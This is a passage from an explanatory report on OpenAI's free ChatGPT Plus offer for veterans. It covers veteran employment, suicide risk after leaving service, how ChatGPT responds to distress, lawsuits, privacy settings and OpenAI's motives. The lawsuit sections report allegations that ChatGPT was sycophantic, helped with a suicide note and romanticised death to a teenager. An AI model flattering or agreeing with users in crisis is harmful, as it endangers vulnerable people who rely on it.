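| September 2025 | 2.4% |
| November 2025 | 4.3% |
| December 2025 | 5.1% |
| January 2026 | 5.9% |
| February 2026 | 4.8% |
| August 2026 | 3.5% |
| September 2026 | 4.1% |
| October 2026 | 3.4% |

Part of this movement is seasonal, and part is chance, because the survey reaches relatively few veterans. The 2025 average was 3.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation of Veterans* (2026). The figures can't show whether OpenAI's offer has helped. About 4.3 million post-9/11 veterans are working or looking for work, so even if all 20,000 people who redeemed the free year were among them, they would make up about 0.5% of that group.

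The post-9/11 group also includes people who left the military 20 years ago. The youngest veterans are a better match for those leaving now, and they seem to do worse. In December 2025, unemployment was 14.8% among veterans aged 18 to 24 and 8.4% among others of that age, according to IVMF. The gap is uncertain because only about 15,000 veterans that young were unemployed nationwide on average in 2025, and a survey of 60,000 households would be expected to find about seven of them.

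Unemployment figures also leave out people who take jobs below their abilities. A sergeant who led eight people and now stacks shelves counts as employed. A better description of her military experience in civilian terms might help her more than it would help someone with no job, but it would not change the monthly unemployment rate.

Many veterans have traditionally avoided having to translate their experience into civilian terms by working for the government, where managers are more likely to understand military service. In 2025, 16.2% of employed post-9/11 veterans worked for the federal government, compared with 2.1% of nonveterans. But federal employment had fallen to its lowest level in over a decade, Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer said in response to the November 2025 jobs report, according to Military Times. More veterans may therefore have to explain their military experience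 to private employers. When ChatGPT suggests federal jobs, veterans can have it search the web for current openings.

AI may also be reducing the number of jobs available. US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026, 16% more than in April, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm found that AI had become the reason companies gave most often, mainly in technology. Companies may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones. The figures don't separate veterans from other workers.

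The 100 chats suggest technology as one field, with requests about cybersecurity courses and cloud computing certificates. Some employers have found they still need people. Military Times reported in July that Ford sought 300 to 350 engineers after AI did a poor job of quality control. Ben Dufay, who directs career preparation at IVMF, told the outlet that employers "don't know what they want out of AI". A veteran who starts a four-year degree now will look for work around 2030, and ChatGPT cannot reliably predict which entry-level jobs will exist by then.

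## Veterans in distress and what ChatGPT does

OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to veterans mainly for help with jobs and benefits, but some of those who use it this way will be in serious distress. A veteran who wants help with a disability claim for post-traumatic stress has to describe the symptoms and often the events behind them. Another may ask for a better resume after months of rejections, then write that there is no point in going on.

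Veterans in crisis can reach a trained person at the Veterans Crisis Line at any hour by dialing 988 and then pressing 1. The line also serves people still in the military.

Many people who file disability claims before leaving the military may also be in distress. VA gives them a health exam that includes questions about depression, suicide risk, alcohol, post-traumatic stress and violence. GAO's *Military to Civilian Transition* (2025) reports that VA's contractors carried out about 50,500 of these exams between May 2023 and April 2024, and that about 67% of the people examined had a positive result for at least one problem. A positive result indicates a higher risk and is not a diagnosis. VA and the Defense Department had changed two of the question sets without testing the new versions, which may have raised the number of positive results. Even if the true share were half as large, it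 would be about a third of the people who file early claims, and OpenAI offers the same people help with forms and paperwork.

MDedge's *Veteran Suicide Rate Declines Slightly, VA Report Shows* lists pain as a factor in 52.3% of veteran suicides and sleep problems in 51.5%. Veterans also regularly describe both in disability claims, so a chatbot can't treat every mention of them as a warning sign of suicide.

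### Suicide risk after leaving the military

In the first year after people leave the military, their suicide rate has been about 2.5 times that of the active-duty population, according to GAO. The figure comes from a 2016 study by Yu-Chu Shen of the Naval Postgraduate School and two colleagues, so it doesn't cover anyone who left in the past ten years. Reuters Health's *Veterans may face higher risk of suicide during first year home* reported that the risk was 2.5 times as high in the first three months after leaving and almost three times as high from three to 12 months. According to GAO, the rate stayed at about 2.5 times the active-duty rate for the first three years.

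The study compared veterans with people who still had a military job, military health care and colleagues who saw them every day. Losing these may account for much of the difference, but some people leave the military because of an injury or illness that had already put them at risk.

A later study followed people for six years after they left the military and counted 3,030 suicides. Rates rose over the first six months and generally peaked between six and 12 months, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Rates Peak Among Veterans* (2020). The rate among those aged 17 to 19 was 4.5 times that of people over 40. People who redeem OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Plus on the day they leave will have it throughout the peak, but if they redeem it 12 months earlier, they will be back on the basic version when the risk starts to rise.

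Official help can arrive late in this period. The Defense Department's inTransition programme offers coaching and connects people with mental health care. The department automatically enrols anyone who received care for mental health or a traumatic brain injury in their last year of service. But GAO found that the programme did not contact them until two to three months after they left, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported.

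VA's latest annual report, released in February 2026, covers veterans of all ages through 2023. In that year 6,398 veterans died by suicide, an average of 17.5 a day, compared with 6,442 the year before. The rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and roughly 61% of those who died had not received VA health care in their last year of life, according to *VA Releases Newest Veteran Suicide Data. Here's What They Found* (2026). Some groups think the official count is too low. Mission Roll Call's *State of Veteran Suicide 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of up to 24 deaths a day from America's Warrior Partnership, a nonprofit.

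About seven in every 20,000 veterans die by suicide each year, according to VA figures, and more than 20,000 people redeemed OpenAI's offer in its first year. A group of that size would probably have a few suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, so a single suicide would not show that the chatbot contributed.

### Recognising distress, calming, referring and treating

A chatbot might do four different things for a person in distress:

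- **Recognise distress.** It has to notice the danger in what the person writes. This is easy when someone mentions suicide and much harder when a veteran who is used to playing down problems writes that he is "just tired of everything".
- **Calm the conversation.** It responds in a way that lowers the person's agitation. Agreeing with everything can feel calming but do harm, for example if the person believes that their family would be better off without them.
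- **Refer the person to human help.** It gives a crisis number or suggests a doctor, a friend or a local service.
- **Act as a therapist.** It assesses the person's condition, chooses a treatment, follows their progress over weeks and takes some responsibility if they get worse.

OpenAI promises the first three. When it launched the veterans' offer, a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company trained ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, "de-escalate conversations" and guide people towards real-world help. Veterans can still use ChatGPT as a therapist, although OpenAI did not offer it to them as one.

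Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it alerted nobody. The law would have required a human therapist to report the danger. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. A veteran could therefore be wrong to believe that someone is watching over the conversation.

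### If ChatGPT doesn't know that the user is a veteran

The OpenAI spokesperson also said that when a user is identified as a servicemember or veteran, the model's responses include help meant for veterans. The spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the company had done "quite a bit of testing on this", but OpenAI does not appear to have published the results.

The promise depends on what the model knows, and that varies:

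| What the user has told ChatGPT | What the model can know |
|---|---|
| Mentions military service in the same chat | That the user has served |
| Mentions a rank, a job code or a DD-214 | Probably the same, by inference |
| Mentioned service only in an earlier chat | The same, if ChatGPT's memory is on and kept that detail |
| Has never mentioned service | Nothing, unless OpenAI supplies the information |

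A veteran could easily use ChatGPT to translate an Army evaluation report in January, then open a new chat in March and write only about a divorce. If memory is off, or did not save the detail about the Army, nothing would prompt the model to suggest a veterans' service.

The last row is odd for people who redeemed the free year, because OpenAI had an outside company check their military status first. OpenAI could pass that status to the model, so that a veteran in crisis would not have to mention it. OpenAI has not said whether it does this, and some veterans might object to having their military status included in every chat.

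If ChatGPT doesn't know that a user is a veteran, it should still refer them to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that in the US the company trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988, the national line. Veterans who call 988 can press 1 to reach the Veterans Crisis Line, so the missing information matters little in an emergency. It matters more when someone needs help but is not about to attempt suicide. According to the veterans' organisation DAV, VA offers same-day emergency mental health services at all its facilities. ChatGPT is unlikely to suggest these services if it assumes the user is a civilian.

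Outside researchers could easily check the promise by repeatedly sending the same message from accounts in each of the four situations and counting how often ChatGPT recognised the distress, gave 988 and added the instruction to press 1. Until then, a veteran can remove the doubt by mentioning their service in the chat.

### OpenAI's changes since October 2025

Two weeks before it launched the veterans' offer, OpenAI announced that it had changed ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It also expanded access to crisis lines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

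OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people. Among 20,000 veterans who used ChatGPT every week and showed these signs at the same rate as other users, it would be about 30.

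OpenAI published several measures of the improvement:

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that fell short of its standard in sensitive conversations | 65–80% fewer | OpenAI |
| Problematic answers in difficult cases that clinicians reviewed | 52% fewer than GPT-4o, an older model | KTNV |
| Answers that met its standard in tests about suicide | 91%, up from 77% | *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* |

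The last row, from the news report *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, is the most informative because it shows how much was left to fix. The failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. Companies often fill such tests with unusually hard cases, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily handle 9% of real conversations badly. But OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard for passing them. The figures also describe a version of GPT-5, and the company has released newer models since.

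OpenAI had warned before these changes that its safeguards worked less well in long conversations. It reported that the updated GPT-5 was more reliable in them, and in February 2026 it described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time. A veteran might mention an unpaid bill, then a separation, then a week without sleep. A model that judges each message separately could miss the pattern because each one looks ordinary.

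OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users over 18 choose a trusted contact, whom the company may notify when the user seems to need support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* stresses that this does not replace crisis services. A veteran could choose a friend from their old unit, who might live far away but would know how to talk to them. The feature helps only people who set it up before they need it, so OpenAI could promote it to veterans when they redeem the free year.

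### The lawsuits over suicides

When OpenAI launched the veterans' offer, it already faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged people to kill themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had sued in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in early November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that these suits accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when it should not.

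In February 2026 a California court combined 12 cases into one proceeding. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of the suits concern deaths. Two of the people who sued in October, for example, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, and both are recovering, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

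Other courts are hearing related cases. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety without good grounds, and their examples include failing to discourage suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

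No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families could win by proving that a design defect made it dangerous and caused the harm. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, they would have to prove that the company was careless, which is usually harder.

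In the Raine case, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It told the court that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reported that the company also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, whose terms forbid using it for self-harm, and that Section 230, a federal law on online content, blocks the suit. In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that early court filings often leave out relevant facts.

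The number of referrals helps OpenAI's defence, but it also shows the limits of referrals. A chatbot can repeatedly recognise distress and suggest help while the person keeps talking to it and never contacts anyone. The courts have to decide whether the rest of the conversation made things worse.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died more recently, in April 2026. His family alleges that he began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that it romanticised death instead of ending the conversation. These are one side's allegations, but they concern a period well after the October 2025 changes. His lawyers also say he had no history of mental health problems, which would make it harder for OpenAI to blame earlier risk factors, as it did in the Raine case.

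None of the people who died appears, from public accounts, to have been a veteran. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists five people in the early wrongful-death suits, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. If a veteran's family sued, OpenAI could point to risk factors that many veterans have. The family could reply that the company chose to promote ChatGPT to a group it knew to be at risk. As evidence, they could cite OpenAI's spokesperson, who told FedScoop in November 2025 that this was "a particularly sensitive issue" for veterans.

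### What independent research has tested

There is much less evidence from outside OpenAI than from the company itself. KTNV mentions a study, which it attributes to the American Psychiatric Association, from the months before the October 2025 changes. It found that the major AI companies' chatbots needed "further refinement" in how they respond to mental health concerns. There appear to be no published scores from independent tests of how ChatGPT's late-2026 models answer questions about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues found delays in ChatGPT Health's advice on emergencies, which is a reason for caution, but their test covered medical advice in general.

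No published trial appears to have tested ChatGPT as emotional support for veterans. Such a trial could not realistically use suicides as its measure. At the rate for all veterans, a group of 10,000 would have three or four suicides in a year. Even if ChatGPT halved the risk in one of two such groups, they would differ by only about two deaths, which could easily be chance.

Researchers could instead give half of the volunteers a chatbot and the other half a card with the number of a crisis line and details of local services. They could count how many in each group called the line, made a first appointment or kept going to appointments over the next six months. They would also need to record whether people with the chatbot talked less to friends and clinicians, because a conversation that brings relief could lead someone to put off seeking treatment.

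### VA keeps its AI tools away from veterans

VA also uses AI in suicide prevention, but its officials have stressed that the tools only help train staff and support interventions led by clinicians, and do not engage with veterans, Nextgov/FCW reported. Trained staff have a chance to catch a tool's mistake before it affects a veteran, whereas only the user sees ChatGPT's mistakes and may be in no state to judge them.

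VA's approach also has a weakness, because its clinicians can help only the patients they see. About six in ten veterans who died by suicide in 2023 had not received VA care in their last year. Some may have had other doctors, but software that supports VA clinicians could not have helped them through VA. Veterans who avoid VA may still use ChatGPT for other tasks, such as writing a resume.

### The case for a chatbot at night

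When VA's contractors offered people a referral to inTransition during the exit exam, 52% declined. VA does not record why, but its officials noted that some may already have been in treatment. Others may have felt ashamed or feared that a record of treatment would hurt their career. Someone who won't tell a doctor that they are struggling may find it easier to tell ChatGPT. If ChatGPT responds well, its reply could be the first suggestion of treatment they receive.

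Delays in care are another argument for using ChatGPT. Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, responded to VA's 2026 report by calling for action on delays in mental health care, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Takano's Statement on Annual Veterans Suicide Report*. VA's same-day services are for emergencies, so a veteran who is sleeping badly and drinking more may have to wait. In the meantime, ChatGPT could help without acting as a therapist, by explaining common treatments or turning a veteran's account of a month of poor sleep into notes for the appointment.

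The argument about availability is weaker for someone in immediate danger, because the Veterans Crisis Line is also open all night and a person answers it. ChatGPT is more useful to a veteran who is awake at 3 a.m. and doesn't think things are bad enough to call. It can explain that the line takes calls from people who are not suicidal, and help the veteran work out what to say first.

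## The cost after the free year, personal data and OpenAI's interest

Veterans who come to rely on ChatGPT Plus have 12 months before they must decide whether to pay for it. Under OpenAI's terms, the subscription renews at the standard monthly rate unless they cancel before the first billing date after the free year. People who signed up on the first day reached that date in November 2026. Veterans can't redeem the offer twice.

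A servicemember who redeems the offer as early as possible, a year before leaving the military, will start paying for Plus at about the time military pay stops. Cancelling months ahead is risky because Plus may end immediately, and OpenAI won't restore the free months. Setting a reminder to cancel a few days before the year ends is safer.

### What renewals could earn OpenAI

At the list price of $240 each, 20,000 free one-year subscriptions come to $4.8 million. OpenAI's actual cost is unknown. It includes the computing these subscribers use and the fees OpenAI lost from anyone who would have paid.

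OpenAI has not published a renewal rate, so the figures below are only illustrations. They assume that everyone who stays pays $20 a month for a full year, and they use OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

| Share of the 20,000 who stay | Paying subscribers | Revenue in a year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2,000 | $480,000 | 0.001% |
| Half | 10,000 | $2.4 million | 0.005% |
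| Everyone | 20,000 | $4.8 million | 0.01% |

The $50 billion figure comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $4.8 million in about 50 minutes. On 2 December 2026, the company announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The 20,000 veterans and servicemembers would make up 0.02% of those users.

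Even if 1% of the country's 18 million veterans paid for Plus, OpenAI would earn about $43 million a year from them, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

OpenAI can still earn some money from people who cancel by showing them ads. It began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 on the free version and on Go, a cheaper plan, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Huxiu puts advertising revenue at about $3 billion a year. That is about $3 for each of the more than 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February, though American users probably bring in more than average.

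OpenAI has reasons to want more subscribers. Its annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. It is not short of money yet, with about $130 billion on its balance sheet. The company told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

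The slowdown could help explain the push for wider use among veterans that Graham reported at the end of November, but there is no direct evidence of a connection. It cannot explain the veterans' offer itself, which OpenAI launched a year before the slowdown.

### Other free and discounted offers

OpenAI has made similar offers to other groups. In August 2025, three months before the veterans' offer, it offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, for $1 per agency (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025).

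Under OpenAI's 2026 *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*, college students got four free months of Plus, worth $80, compared with a year for veterans. Students had to enter a payment method at the start and were charged $20 a month after the free period unless they cancelled. Those who cancelled early lost any remaining free months but kept Plus until the end of the current month, while veterans who cancel may lose it immediately.

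Offers from rivals such as Anthropic and Perplexity are harder to compare, because Axios gave no terms for them and didn't say whether they were for veterans.

### ChatGPT Mil is a separate product

Some servicemembers will already know ChatGPT from work. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon launched a version called ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. It is for unclassified work, such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. Staff may also use it with controlled unclassified information, which needs protection even though it is not secret.

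| | ChatGPT Mil | Free year of ChatGPT Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Military and civilian staff of the Defense Department | People leaving the military and recent veterans |
| Account | Through GenAI.mil | Personal |
| Controlled unclassified information | Allowed | Outside the Pentagon's approval |
| Where the data stays | A separate government environment | OpenAI's systems, in the US and other countries |
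| Training of OpenAI's public models | No | Yes, unless the user turns it off |

OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would not use Pentagon staff's data to train its public or commercial models. Staff get this protection automatically, while a veteran with a personal account has to change a setting to get similar protection.

Having two versions also creates a risk for people in their last year of service. A sergeant who is used to working on unit rosters in ChatGPT Mil might paste one into her personal account while writing her resume. That would move other soldiers' details out of the protected system and might break the rules on handling them.

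The known link between ChatGPT Mil and the veterans' offer is OpenAI for Government, the company's public-sector business. ChatGPT Mil belongs to it, and Katrina Mulligan, who presented the veterans' offer to reporters, works there. Nothing published shows that the products share data or that the Pentagon asked for the veterans' offer.

### What OpenAI may do with uploaded documents

A veteran may want to upload a DD-214, medical records or a VA decision letter. A DD-214 can help an identity thief if it includes a Social Security number. Medical records may contain therapy notes, and a decision letter can list the veteran's conditions and ratings. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, treats all of these as user content, like anything typed into a chat.

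OpenAI may train its models on that content. Training is on by default for Plus accounts, but users can stop it by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The change applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so users should make it before uploading anything. Voice mode has its own control. Even with training off, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down.

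OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It may keep them longer for legal or security reasons. Deleting a chat doesn't remove text that OpenAI has already separated from the account and kept for training.

The policy lets OpenAI disclose personal data to its service providers, to a company that acquires OpenAI, and to the authorities when the law requires it. OpenAI may also share data to detect or prevent fraud. If a veteran asked ChatGPT to exaggerate his symptoms and then filed a disability claim, investigators who obtained the chat could use it as evidence that he knowingly made a false statement.

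Plus has no ads, but a veteran who returns to the free version may see them. If ad personalisation and memory are both on, OpenAI may use past chats to choose the ads. It does not give those chats to advertisers or place ads next to conversations about personal or mental health, but it could show an ad from a lender it has approved below an answer about a VA home loan. Users can turn off personalisation, or remove ads from the free version by accepting lower usage limits.

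### Why HIPAA does not protect the uploaded copy

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, applies to health care providers, insurers and contractors that handle records for them. OpenAI is none of these when it offers ChatGPT to consumers, according to JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*. *Health care without the hospital*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that HIPAA does not typically cover apps offered directly to consumers. If a veteran downloads a record from a VA hospital and uploads it to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's.

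Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law and that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. However, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* acknowledges that state laws in Washington and Nevada may cover some of the health information users provide.

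Her point about changing terms has some support. When OpenAI announced a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep health information separate from other chats and not to train its models on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Under the notice of November 2026, OpenAI still does not train its main models on records that users sync from a medical provider or health app, but it may train on conversations that refer to them. For example, if a veteran asks about a synced diagnosis of post-traumatic stress, OpenAI may train on an answer that repeats the diagnosis, unless the veteran has turned training off.

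The way a veteran shares a medical record therefore makes a difference:

| How the veteran shares it | Can OpenAI train on it? |
|---|---|
| Uploads it to an ordinary chat with the default settings | Yes |
| Uploads it after turning training off | No, unless the veteran rates an answer |
| Uploads it to a temporary chat | No |
| Syncs it through ChatGPT's health feature | Not on the synced record, but possibly on chats about it |

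A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history or create memories, but OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days. If the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat, and the account's training setting determines whether OpenAI may use it to train models.

### What the verification companies receive

To prove their military status, veterans also give information to ID.me, which passes the result to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, identity-checking vendors may act only on OpenAI's instructions, but veterans also have accounts with ID.me.

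ID.me promises never to sell users' data. It also promotes store discounts to military members, including 40% off at Under Armour, so it has its own commercial interest in knowing who has served. Many veterans may already have an account, since ID.me says it has more than 172 million members and works with 22 federal agencies.

People who redeemed the offer before the switch to ID.me verified their status through SheerID. In its post about the offer, SheerID advertised "verified, permissioned data" that other companies could feed into their marketing software. The post does not show that OpenAI used veterans' data this way.

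### Practical precautions

A veteran can reduce most of these risks in a few minutes:

- Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" before the first upload, and check the separate setting for voice.
- Paste only the relevant passage of a document. A question about one paragraph of a decision letter rarely needs the whole letter.
- Remove names, addresses, Social Security numbers and VA file numbers, including those of other people.
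- Use a temporary chat for medical or very personal questions. Mention military service in it, because ChatGPT may not otherwise know.
- Don't rate answers in a sensitive conversation.
- Keep anything from military systems out of a personal account unless its release is clearly permitted.
- Delete sensitive chats after saving anything useful elsewhere.
- Before the free year ends, decide whether to keep paying. Anyone who returns to the free version should then check the ad and memory settings.

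These steps can make ChatGPT less useful. It can't use details from a temporary chat in later conversations, so the veteran may have to explain the same injury again. Removing too much from a medical record can also make the answer worse. Explaining a diagnosis may require the dates of treatment, though it almost never requires a name.

### Is the offer a gift or marketing?

In its launch post, OpenAI called the offer "our small way of saying thank you" to people who have served. A sceptic could describe it as an ordinary free trial aimed at a group the public admires.

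The terms support part of that view, because OpenAI earns money from everyone who renews after the free year. But renewals would bring in little money, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for the offer. OpenAI could gain more from veterans getting used to ChatGPT. People leaving the military often need new tools for a new job, and after a year ChatGPT's memory may hold much of their career history, which would give them a reason to keep using it. They might also recommend it to an employer. This is plausible, but OpenAI has released no data that would test it.

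In a post for potential clients, SheerID said OpenAI was "cultivating deep customer loyalty and brand advocacy" in a community with $1.2 trillion in spending power. According to SheerID's research, 84% of the military are more loyal to brands that give them exclusive offers, and 97% would share one with others. SheerID benefits from these findings because it sells the eligibility checks that make exclusive offers possible. People who feel loyal to a company may also still cancel when a $20 bill arrives. The post is good evidence of how SheerID sells its services, but it doesn't show why OpenAI made the offer.

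The sceptic can also point to OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which is worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is about 40 times the list price of all 20,000 free years, so goodwill among military people could be worth far more to OpenAI than their subscriptions. Mulligan's role makes the idea reasonable, but there is no evidence that the offer influenced a contract.

Vikki Lampton and Troy Peterson, the veterans at OpenAI who pressed for the offer, could have had generous reasons even if executives approved it because it would help the business. This account of their role comes from OpenAI and its staff, but nothing published contradicts it. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, a veteran who gets a better resume from the free year and cancels on time has paid nothing.

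This reply depends on ChatGPT helping these veterans, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out the personal data they share. Veterans who don't know that OpenAI uses their chats for training by default can't weigh that against the benefit.

The eligibility rules fit both explanations. People close to leaving the military have the most to arrange, and they are choosing new tools. The default settings are more revealing, although OpenAI may simply have kept the training default it uses for other Plus subscribers. It could turn training off for everyone who redeems the offer, as it does for business customers, and move people to the free version after 12 months unless they choose to pay. OpenAI would lose some training data and the fees of people who forgot to cancel, but veterans would get the same free year.
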